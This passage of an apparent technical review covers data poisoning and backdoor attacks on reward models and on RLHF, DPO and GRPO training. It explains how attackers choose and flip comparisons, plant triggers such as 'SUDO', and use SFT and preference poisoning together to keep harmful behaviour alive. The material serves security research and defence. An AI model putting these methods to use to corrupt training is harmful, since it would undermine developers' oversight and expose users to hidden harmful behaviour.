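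Balancing the data by removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference didn't reliably fix the problem. On WebGPT the length correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing. On the automatically labeled dataset the correlation stayed at 0.62.

Length bias also affects newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a modified reward, the average rose only to 1,178 tokens, and the chat score still improved substantially. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of several reward models designed to ignore length still had a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length.

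Some developers have overcorrected for length bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models ranked correct answers to school math problems above wrong ones of about 180 words. Each correct answer had a short version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An unbiased model would succeed equally often with either version. An older model did better with the padded answers, but several recent ones did worse, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

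### Telling a planted bias from a natural one

An auditor first has to establish that the reward model responds to length itself. A correlation between reward and length isn't enough, because longer answers may score higher for containing more information. One of the recent models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected still had a positive reward–length correlation of 0.27 on a general benchmark.

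Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, offer a better way to measure the effect of length on reward scores. They have a language model rewrite a long answer to be shorter, then rewrite the short version to be longer again, and they compare the scores of the two rewrites. They leave out the original answer because rewriting also fixes typos and changes the tone, and those changes would look like an effect of length. Both rewrites contain such changes, so they tend to cancel out. On several leading reward models of the time, this method found a much smaller effect of length than comparing the average scores of long and short answers.

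An auditor has to look at the comparisons to find the origin of the effect. Even a perfect measurement of the effect isn't enough, because the scores contain no information about the annotators' motives.

RankPoison should leave a recognizable pattern among pairs that a clean reward model scores about equally, though the researchers didn't test for it. The third step flips every comparison in the pool whose length difference exceeds some cutoff, so above that cutoff the longer answer never loses. A natural bias would make the longer answer win more often as the difference grew, but it would still lose sometimes. An attacker who controls only a few annotators would produce this pattern only in their work, so the auditor would need to know who labeled what. Having other people relabel a sample would also help, as long as the auditor compares overall win rates rather than individual labels,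 because honest people will disagree on many of these close calls.

If the attack uses a trigger, the auditor needs to do the same analysis separately for each type of prompt. The "How" attack raised the share of affected comparisons in which the reward model preferred the longer answer from 33 to 65 percent, while the share in the other comparisons stayed near 44 percent. Natural preferences can also vary with the type of question, so the auditor needs trusted labels for "How" questions to know what share is normal.

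Finding the bias, planted or not, is easier than removing it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens while training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has gone away or moved to another feature. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the corrected reward, by best-of-N or full training, and checking the answers for changes in confidence and flattery as well as length.

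## When does optimizing against a corrupted reward make the error larger?

A planted one-point bonus for one kind of answer may barely change a language model's answers, or it may lead the model to give that kind of answer most of the time. The outcome depends on how often the model already gives such answers, how strongly the KL penalty restrains it, and how the training method finds high-scoring answers.

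### The best policy under a planted bonus

The odds rule from the dog example is a special case of an exact formula for the policy that maximizes E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a given prompt x, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

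The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

If poisoning adds a bonus Δ to the score of every answer of a favored kind, the odds of those answers under the new π* are e^(Δ/β) times their odds under the best policy for the clean reward model. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is e^5, or about 148. If all other scores are equal and the reference policy gives the favored answers 1 percent of the time, their odds rise from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, or a 60 percent share. If the reference policy gives them one time in a million, their share rises to only 0.015 percent.

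Rarity protects less than this suggests, because the bonus an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. At β = 0.2, a bonus of 0.92 points raises a 1 percent share to half of all answers, and a bonus of 2.8 points does the same for a share of one in a million.

In the one-feature reward model from earlier, a brand's fitted weight was log(wins / losses). The best policy therefore multiplies the brand's odds by

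(wins / losses)^(1/β)

With 2,100 wins and 100 losses, that factor is 21 at β = 1, 441 at β = 0.5 and about 4 million at β = 0.2. A brand that started in 1 percent of answers would end up in 17.5, 82 and nearly 100 percent, respectively. At β = 1 the policy shifts the odds by the ratio of wins to losses in the comparisons, and at lower β it shifts them by more. The 2,000 flips that moved the length weight by 0.2 would multiply the odds of a longer answer by 2.7 at β = 0.2, even though the reward model would still score the shorter one higher.

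The favored answers may also have low honest scores. If a harmful answer scores 3 points below a refusal before poisoning, a bonus of 1 leaves it 2 points behind, and optimization at β = 0.2 divides its odds by about 22,000. The policy is still less safe than if it had been trained with a clean reward model, but harmful answers become rarer during training. They become more common only if the bonus is larger than the original gap.

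### Best-of-N over several rounds

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a bonus large enough to put the planted content first has the same effect as one ten times larger. If the reward model always ranks that content first, it wins whenever at least one of the N answers contains it. A starting share p becomes

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the policy then learns to imitate the winners perfectly, this is the starting share for the next round. Three rounds with N = 32 have the same effect as choosing once from 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 answers. The table gives the resulting shares in percent, along with the share for the best policy under the KL penalty when Δ/β = 5.

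| Starting share | Best policy, Δ/β = 5 | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 97 | about 100 | about 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 | about 100 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.2 | 64 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.0032 | 0.10 | 3.2 |

A single round can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. Repeating the round removes that limit, because each round starts from the inflated share the last one produced.

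Real training is slower than the formula predicts. In Baumgärtner and colleagues' HH-RLHF attack, which planted praise for Coca-Cola, 8 percent of responses contained the praise at the start. The formula predicts 93 percent after one round, but the share reached only 56 percent, though the difference no longer mattered by the third round. Either the reward model didn't always rank the praise first, or the policy imitated the top-ranked responses imperfectly.

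The same process can remove a behavior. If the reward model always ranks answers with that behavior last, best-of-N selects one only when all N answers have it, so the behavior's share falls from p to p^N. One round of best-of-32 would reduce a behavior found in 90 percent of answers to about 3 percent.

### Learning only from sampled answers

The formula for π* covers every possible answer, including those the policy would almost never give, but PPO and GRPO can only reinforce answers the policy has produced. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 prompts and samples 16 answers to each. A type of answer with a one-in-a-million probability has only a 15 percent chance of appearing during the run. A type with a 1 percent probability has the same chance of appearing among the 16 answers to a single prompt. Training on other answers may make the rare type more likely, since all answers depend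 on the same parameters, but the bonus has no effect until the policy produces an answer of that type.

Once it does turn up, GRPO can reinforce it strongly. The size of the push on answer i depends on its "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 15 of 16 answers have equal scores and the planted one scores Δ higher. Its score is 15Δ/16 above the group's mean, and the standard deviation is Δ√15/16. Dividing the first by the second gives the planted answer an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each of the others gets −0.26. Δ cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 changes the policy as much as a bonus of 100.

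Scores usually differ even without the bonus, which weakens the effect of a small bonus. If the 15 other scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the planted answer would otherwise have an average score, a bonus of 1 gives it an advantage of 0.94. A bonus of 5 raises the advantage to 3.0, and a bonus of 20 raises it to 3.8. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a slight bias on prompts where the reward model would otherwise score the answers almost equally, but it caps the influence of an extreme score.

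If k of the 16 answers contain the planted content and the scores are otherwise equal, the advantages of those k answers add up to √(k(16 − k)). This sum is 3.9 when one answer contains the content, rises to a maximum of 8 when half of them do, and falls to 0 when all of them do. The planted behavior should therefore spread slowly while it is rare and fastest when it appears in about half the answers.

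Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, found the same peak when they calculated the effect of poisoned answers on GRPO. They studied a group of computers that train copies of a model and share the copies' answers. In one experiment, a malicious participant supplied a quarter of the answers. Each correctly solved a math problem but opened with "All hail to the thief". The reward was a simple rule that checked the final answer and gave nothing for the phrase, yet nearly all of the honest copies' answers contained it after about 40 training steps. The phrase was associated with high rewards because the planted solutions were more reliably correct than the copies' own.

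KL penalties with β = 0.01 and 0.1 gave minimal protection and interfered with ordinary learning. The attack did fail when the attacker supplied only a very small share of the answers to each prompt. Unlike someone who poisons comparisons, this attacker could put answers into training that the policy would never have sampled.

### Why a small average error is no guarantee

A developer who tests a reward model on the reference policy's answers will barely notice the planted bonus. If 1 percent of those answers have scores that are 1 point too high, the average error is 0.01. After optimization with β = 0.2, answers that get the bonus make up 60 percent of the policy's output, so the average error on its answers rises to 0.6 even though the reward model hasn't changed.

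However small the average error is, optimizing against the corrupted reward can make it larger if β is small enough. If the same bonus of 1 goes to answers with a probability of one in a million, the average error is 0.000001. With β = 0.05, the best policy would still give those answers 99.8 percent of the time.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites related theory, including a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that fitting a linear reward model in the usual way recovers the true reward as comparisons accumulate, yet a policy trained on the fitted model can still fail. A pessimistic version of the fit succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough. The paper also cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, an imperfect reward is impossible to hack only if it ranks all policies in the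 same order as the true reward, which is a very demanding condition.

### Overoptimization without an attacker

Most measurements of how reward errors grow come from studies of accidental errors. The standard experiment is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of human annotators, to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

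The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N score would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25 and return to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from tests with N up to 1,000 and confirmed its prediction with N up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, so training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline.

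Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

Purely random errors can't explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

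Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and error have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy score is real. More optimization then always improves quality, but by less than the proxy score indicates. Quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing on unusual answers. Poisoning produces such errors deliberately. A backdoor might not lower the gold score in this kind of test, because the test prompts would not contain the trigger.

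More honest comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that under a simple model with normally distributed quality, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The K part limits how far a policy can select for quality without moving away from its starting point. The log M part applies because the comparisons can only reveal good answers among those they contain, and the best of M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. Going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises the data limit by only 22 percent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

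This suggests setting K to about log M, because the comparisons can't support a larger budget. That limit is reasonable for accidental errors but does little against planted ones. If a type of answer starts with probability p, the policy can shift to producing only that type at a KL divergence of log(1/p). A budget of log M therefore allows this for content as rare as one answer in M. With 300,000 comparisons the budget is 12.6, while content that starts at 1 percent needs only 4.6. A backdoor needs even less if the developer averages the divergence over all prompts, because few of them contain the trigger.

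### Errors that a KL penalty can't contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty gives no protection against some errors. Whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t². Answers that score above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million. A policy that gives them 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the original policy. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000,000 once in 10,000 times gains at least 100 points, with a divergence of 0.0017. With higher thresholds, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence gets as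 close to 0 as one likes. If the extreme scores come from errors, the policy's true quality may be no better than at the start.

With a light tail, this trick requires a large divergence. If the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), giving answers that score above 1,000 1 percent of the time still gains about 10 points, but the divergence is about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can produce arbitrarily high true quality.

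Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. An automated search for high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting. Its best result scored about 1.9 points above the average answer from Llama 7B-chat, but was so improbable that a model that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise its average score by about 0.02 points.

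This evidence is only mildly reassuring about poisoning. A planted bonus of 3 points isn't heavy-tailed, but capping the scores, which prevents the catastrophic case, might not affect it. The bonus also breaks the independence assumption, because the attacker decides which answers receive it. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption probably fails for ordinary reward errors too.

### Collecting new comparisons between rounds

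Many developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers and then optimize again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works over four rounds, using a small policy (410 million parameters) and labels from a gold reward model.

After the first round, policies that moved too far from the starting point had gold scores below zero. Later rounds prevented this collapse, but the gains mostly leveled off after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best approach was to train the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the policy from the SFT model each time. Policies that instead continued from the previous round's weights overoptimized in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

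These labels contained no poison, but the one-feature model shows what might happen if an attacker poisoned only the first round. The brand with 2,100 wins and 100 losses appears in 82 percent of answers at β = 0.5. Honest annotators then label 10,000 new comparisons. In about 3,000 of these, only one answer mentions the brand, and it wins half of them. Pooling both rounds gives 3,600 wins and 1,600 losses. A policy restarted from the SFT model would then mention the brand in about 5 percent of answers. Because the first round made the brand so common, honest annotators saw it often enough to undo most of the damage.

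A policy that continues from the last round does much worse. If the penalty now measures distance from that corrupted policy, training against the pooled reward model raises the brand's share from 82 to 96 percent. Even a reward model trained only on the new comparisons, which neither rewards nor penalizes the brand, leaves the share at 82 percent. Removing the planted behavior from such a policy requires a reward model that penalizes it.

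Pooling is also a compromise, because training a reward model on only the new comparisons and restarting would return the brand to its original 1 percent. New comparisons won't correct a backdoor if honest annotators never see the trigger.

### What it takes to force a whole policy

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* considers an attacker who wants to steer the whole policy to a target. The attacker knows the entire setup and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The reward is linear in those features.

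When there are no honest comparisons, the attacker needs at most

λ‖ω‖² / 0.278

injected ones. Here ω is the list of reward weights that would produce the target policy, ‖ω‖ is its length, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights during reward training. If λ = 1 and ‖ω‖ = 5, 90 comparisons are enough. With 40,000 honest comparisons already in the dataset, the corresponding bound for single answers is about 1.4 million. Both figures are upper bounds, so a clever attacker may need far fewer, especially if the honest comparisons already favor the target.

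A stronger KL penalty also makes the policy harder to move. Moving a policy a given distance from its reference takes twice the score differences at β = 0.4 as at β = 0.2. If the reward and the policy use the same features, doubling β doubles ‖ω‖, which quadruples the bound without honest data and roughly doubles it with 40,000 honest comparisons.

The paper also finds that the farther the target is from the reference policy, the more comparisons an attack on DPO needs relative to one on RLHF. However, theAI-proven minimum for DPO is calculated by subtracting the size of the honest dataset. With a large dataset and a modest target, that minimum falls below zero, and the result guarantees nothing about how the two methods compare.

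### Targets that no cheap attack can reach

In some linear problems, no amount of corruption can make an attacker's chosen behavior optimal. Suppose a reward is a weight times the number of tokens in an answer. An answer of 100 tokens always scores halfway between answers of 50 and 150, so no weight can make it score higher than both. Poisoning could only make this reward favor the longest or shortest answer.

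Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this idea into a general test. They study an agent that learns by trial and error over a sequence of decisions, while an attacker alters the rewards it receives. Both the rewards and the chances of moving from one situation to another are linear in known features. The test searches for a false reward function that meets three conditions:

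- In every situation the target policy can reach, the target action is better than any other by a margin ε.
- The rewards for the target actions are unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing once the agent complies.
- The weights stay within a fixed size limit.

If the largest possible margin is above zero, an attack can succeed with a total amount of alteration that grows more slowly than the length of training, because the agent gradually stops trying other actions and the attacker has less to alter. For an attacker who starts without knowing the environment, the proven total grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, under some further assumptions. Training 10,000 times as long would then require 1,000 times as much alteration. If the largest margin is zero or less, no attack with such slow growth in alteration can reliably force the target, even when the learning algorithm has no special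 defenses.

The test was checked on three standard control tasks, using a learned linear approximation of each. When the test predicted vulnerability, the agent adopted the attacker's behavior in 97 to 100 percent of cases. When it predicted robustness, the attack failed to produce that behavior in 88 to 93 percent of cases. The prediction applies to the approximation rather than the task, and different training runs on the same task could produce both vulnerable and robust versions.

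Attacks on language models differ from this setting because the attacker usually corrupts comparisons before training and can't adjust individual rewards as the policy learns. A neural reward model can also learn new features, such as one for medium length, that make a formerly impossible target reachable. The linear result still shows that an attacker's options depend on what the reward model can represent, as well as on how many comparisons the attacker controls. Given these differences, though, it doesn't show that any particular reward model is safe.

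## Why do some experiments find that reinforcement learning blocks the poison and others that it spreads it?

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their backdoor attack, but Baumgärtner and colleagues report that reinforcement learning "effectively amplifies" their brand attack. In most of their experiments, a single round of training doubled the share of planted answers. The amount of poison can't explain the disagreement, because the backdoor failed at a poison rate of 4 percent, while most of the brand attacks on Stanford's data succeeded at 1 percent.

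The table compares the main attacks on training that uses a learned reward model, including one that poisons only the SFT data. The last three rows come from Sanderson and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could either block or spread the poison with the same data and trigger.

| Study | Planted behavior | Trigger | Poisoned data | Optimizer | Poison rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
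| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers | "SUDO" | SFT and comparisons | PPO, one pass | Up to 4% | Policy stays safe |
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers | "SUDO" | SFT and comparisons | PPO, one pass | 5% | Backdoor appears |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Naming a target | None | SFT and comparisons | Best-of-N | 1% or 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| RankPoison | Longer answers | None | Comparisons | PPO | 5% | Answers 36% longer |
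| Duan and colleagues | Image content | Ordinary phrases | Comparisons | GRPO | 2% | Content in most images in 11 of 12 cases |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful answers | Ordinary sentence | SFT | PPO | 2% | Near zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful answers | Ordinary sentence | Comparisons | PPO | 5% | Near zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful answers | Ordinary sentence | SFT and comparisons | PPO | 2% and 5% | Works on all but the smallest model |

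### Two attacks that fail separately and work together

Sanderson and colleagues used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Their SFT data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 paired a harmful request with a refusal. They poisoned some of these by adding the trigger, "I need an honest answer, no games," and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Their SFT poison rate is a share of the 4,500 refusals, so 2 percent means 90 examples. Those 90 were enough to make a model comply, after SFT, with over 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, while it complied with almost none that didn't.

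The researchers then trained each model further on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, using either PPO with a reward model or DPO. To poison this stage, they added the same trigger to some of the prompts and swapped their labels. They read the answers to 250 new harmful requests and counted how many complied. This count includes answers like "I'm here to help with that request", which contain nothing harmful, so they also used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were.

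When the comparisons were clean, both PPO and DPO reduced the backdoor's success rate to near zero at every model size. Poisoning only the comparisons also failed with PPO, even at a rate of 5 percent. Poisoning both the SFT data and the comparisons worked on the larger models. For Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5 percent of the SFT data (about 23 examples) and 5 percent of the comparisons was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful than others, and poisoning more of the SFT data made them even more harmful.

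The caption for the paper's grid of PPO success rates attributes the results to the 1.7B model, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant to the combined attack, so it's unclear which model the near-zero result for poisoned comparisons comes from. A separate grid of reward scores for Llama-3 8B shows the same pattern, with triggered answers becoming more harmful only when both stages contain poison.

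The researchers call this the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that an attack can look harmless when a tester examines one training stage at a time. The name fits PPO better than DPO, where poisoned comparisons can be dangerous by themselves. These are the DPO results for the 1.7B model, with item counts calculated from the 4,500 refusals and about 42,500 comparisons:

| SFT poison | Comparison poison | Poisoned items | Success rate |
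|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 450 | 100% |
| 0 | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% | about 850 | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues measure the attacker's budget by adding the two percentages. By that measure, the attack in the second row had a larger budget than the one in the third and did worse. But 1 percent of the refusals is 45 examples and 1 percent of the comparisons is 425, so the attack in the second row used fewer poisoned items. Splitting the poison between refusals and comparisons still looks efficient, since about 450 poisoned items did better than 640 in the comparisons alone.

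Attackers who don't coordinate may gain much less. In a test with Llama-3 8B, the researchers planted one trigger in the SFT data and a different one in the comparisons. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other had almost none. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The PPO attack used lower poison rates than the successful one (1 percent and 3 percent), which may have contributed to its failure. Still, the evidence that two attacks strengthen each other under PPO comes from attacks that share a trigger, and two strangers would be unlikely to choose the same one.

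### Why preserving a backdoor is easier than creating one

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why each attack depends on the other. Suppose β is 0.3, as in the PPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues, and the policy starts by giving a harmful answer to 90 percent of triggered requests. If the reward model scores the harmless answer 2 points higher, the best policy gives the harmful one about 1 percent of the time. If the two scores are equal, the rate stays at 90 percent.

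To preserve the backdoor, the poisoned comparisons therefore only have to remove the harmless answer's lead in score when the trigger is present. Creating the backdoor is harder. If the policy starts by giving harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time, equal scores leave that rate unchanged. Raising it to 90 percent would require the harmful answer to score 2.7 points higher than the harmless one, and PPO would also have to sample harmful answers before it could reinforce them.

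In the "SUDO" experiments, poisoning just 0.5 percent of the comparisons pushed the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts below 50 percent. An attacker who has already planted a strong backdoor through SFT might therefore need to poison far less than 5 percent of the comparisons to keep it.

Sanderson and colleagues say that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor works when the comparisons are poisoned too. But in those runs, PPO used the poisoned reward model from the start, so the backdoor may never have been deactivated.

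A better test is to remove the backdoor with clean training and then try to bring it back. The researchers did almost exactly this in an experiment with three stages of training: SFT, DPO and PPO. When the SFT data was poisoned and the DPO data was clean, a reward model with 5 percent poisoned training data could not revive the backdoor during PPO. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO, whether or not it had also been planted during SFT. The pattern was the same for Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B.

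These results suggest that clean DPO removed the SFT backdoor for practical purposes, though some trace of it may remain in the weights. They also fit the formula, because PPO started from the DPO policy and measured its KL penalty against it. Clean DPO therefore changed both the starting point and the reference to a policy that rarely gave harmful answers.

### How often the starting policy gives the planted answer

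How often the policy gives harmful answers to triggered prompts before PPO begins explains more of the results than any other factor. The "SUDO" attack at a 5 percent poisoning rate puts about 2,100 triggered prompts into PPO. If PPO samples one answer to each and the policy gives harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time, the first pass will produce about 2 harmful answers to reinforce. If the policy gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time, there will be about 21, and at 90 percent, about 1,900.

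RankPoison worked with clean SFT data because any policy sometimes writes longer answers, whereas GRPO failed to spread the poison to the image generator, which never drew anime cats. The small policies that Dutta and colleagues trained with PPO already gave harmful answers to many angry requests without angry triggers in their training. The anger backdoor succeeded in these policies even at a poison rate of 1 percent.

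The explanation doesn't account for every result, though. In the brand experiments, praise for refugees and praise for Coca-Cola started out almost equally common, yet only one spread. Qwen3 1.7B is another exception, because it resisted PPO even when 2 percent of the refusals and 10 percent of the comparisons were poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues attribute the 1.7B model's resistance to its limited capacity. But the same model learned the backdoor through DPO, so it had enough capacity to store it. Dutta and colleagues also used PPO to plant a backdoor in Gemma-2B, which is only slightly larger. The resistance may instead come from the 1.7B model's PPO training or from the reward model used with it. One resistant model isn't enough to establish a size threshold.

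### Whether training includes the trigger

An attack without a trigger has a large advantage because it can affect every prompt. Over the same 42,500 prompts, a brand attack has 20 times as many chances to be reinforced as a backdoor whose trigger appears in 5 percent of them.

Including triggered prompts in PPO isn't enough for the attack to succeed. Sanderson and colleagues included them when they poisoned only the comparisons, and the attack still failed. The researchers can't tell whether the prompts are necessary, because when they used clean comparisons, they removed both the triggered prompts from PPO and the false labels from the reward model.

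In the clean runs, the trigger never appeared during PPO, but the policy's backdoor disappeared anyway, so what the policy learned from ordinary requests must have carried over to triggered ones. A poisoned reward model also scores ordinary requests normally, so a developer who ran PPO only on fresh prompts, without the trigger, might get much the same result as with a clean reward model. This defense would take little effort, and an experiment that used a poisoned reward model with fresh prompts could show whether it works.

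Such a defense wouldn't stop an attack that has no trigger. It would also be weaker against triggers that ordinary users type, because those triggers could appear in the fresh prompts.

### How long the training runs

Longer training tends to strengthen an attack that is already working. Rando and Tramèr's attack failed at a poison rate of 3 percent after one pass of PPO but worked after two. The brand attacks grew stronger over repeated rounds of best-of-N, and answers under RankPoison became longer with more passes.

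But longer training can also remove a backdoor. In the clean PPO runs, the scores of triggered answers reached the level of an unpoisoned model and stayed there, while with a poisoned reward model they moved away from that level. The number of training steps therefore explains the size of an effect better than it explains whether the poison spreads. The spread depends on which answers the reward model scores higher and whether the policy ever produces them.

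This matters when comparing studies, because an attack that looks blocked after one pass may only be slow. But more passes don't always make an attack succeed. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) trained Yi-1.5-9b, which had resisted the paper's DPO attack, for up to five passes. The planted names became somewhat more common but still appeared in fewer than 10 percent of answers, and the rate fluctuated instead of rising steadily.

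### Did the SFT data need poison too?

RankPoison and the image attacks show that poisoning the SFT data isn't always necessary. Poisoning it matters for harmful answers because refusal training makes them rare, and poisoned SFT examples can make them common again when the trigger is present. SFT poisoning therefore works mainly by raising how often the model produces the target behavior before reinforcement learning begins.

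The results from Rando and Tramèr are harder to reconcile with this account. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote, without figures, that their attack also works with clean SFT data. But in the 2026 experiments, which used the same collection of comparisons and models of about the same size, poisoning only the comparisons, at a rate of 5 percent, accomplished almost nothing.

One reason may be that the two groups began with different policies. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on 4,500 explicit refusals, and without the trigger those policies complied with almost no harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr trained theirs on the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, each of which an annotator had only judged better than one alternative. Their SFT models were substantially less safe than the same models after clean PPO. Even with clean SFT data, those models may have given enough harmful answers for PPO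 to reinforce.

The poisoned SFT data also had much less effect in the earlier study, where Rando and Tramèr found that over 2,000 poisoned examples did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen topics. Sanderson and colleagues produced one with 90. If the larger set had little effect on the starting policy, leaving it out may not have weakened the attack much, which would make the footnote plausible.

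The experiments differed in how harmful their poisoned answers were. Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with detailed harmful answers, but swapping labels in HH-RLHF can only promote the answer an annotator rejected. In one example, a request for help ambushing a politician, the annotator had preferred "Ummm I have no idea. How could I do that?" to "Wow, this is a very serious question!" Swapping the label rewards the second answer, which isn't more harmful than the first. Many comparisons like this would be weak poison in either stage.

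Rando and Tramèr propose a different reason for RLHF's resistance. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate noisy labels, and this may also help it tolerate malicious ones. Their experiments weaken this explanation, because the reward model was easy to corrupt and the resistance appeared only when the policy was trained against that reward model.

The two groups' experiments differ in other ways that could matter. They used different triggers, and Sanderson and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. To isolate the effect of the starting policy, someone would have to run PPO with the same poisoned reward model on both kinds of SFT model.

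### Is DPO easier to poison than PPO?

DPO doesn't need the policy to produce a planted answer first, which helps most with rare behavior such as the anime cats.

Sanderson and colleagues come closest to comparing DPO and PPO directly. With clean SFT data, the attack succeeded completely with DPO at a poison rate of 2 percent but achieved almost nothing with PPO at 5 percent. However, they used β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. Under the best-policy formula, a one-point bonus multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and by 28 at β = 0.3. They also updated the whole network with DPO but used LoRA with PPO, although they raised PPO's learning rate to compensate. This DPO setup was easier to poison, but the algorithm may account for only part of the difference.

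Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report a much lower threshold of 0.5 percent, or about 212 comparisons from the same collection. Their attacker first trains a clean DPO model and gives each comparison this score:

β log(π(y_chosen|x) / π_ref(y_chosen|x)) − β log(π(y_rejected|x) / π_ref(y_rejected|x))

The attacker ranks the comparisons by DPO's version of the score difference between the two answers, then adds the trigger to the highest-ranked ones and swaps their labels. Clean training separates these pairs most strongly.

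The table gives the average harmfulness of triggered answers from Llama 2 7B, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5.

| Passes over the data | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, selected | 4%, random | 4%, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 4.18 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 2.61 | 3.18 | 4.10 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.48 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

The 212 selected comparisons had done almost no damage after two passes, but after five they did as much as about 1,700 random ones. The 0.5 percent figure therefore depends on both careful selection and long training. With random selection, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the attack on DPO needed 4 to 5 percent, about the same as for PPO in the "SUDO" experiments. A lower β also made the attack stronger, as the formula predicts.

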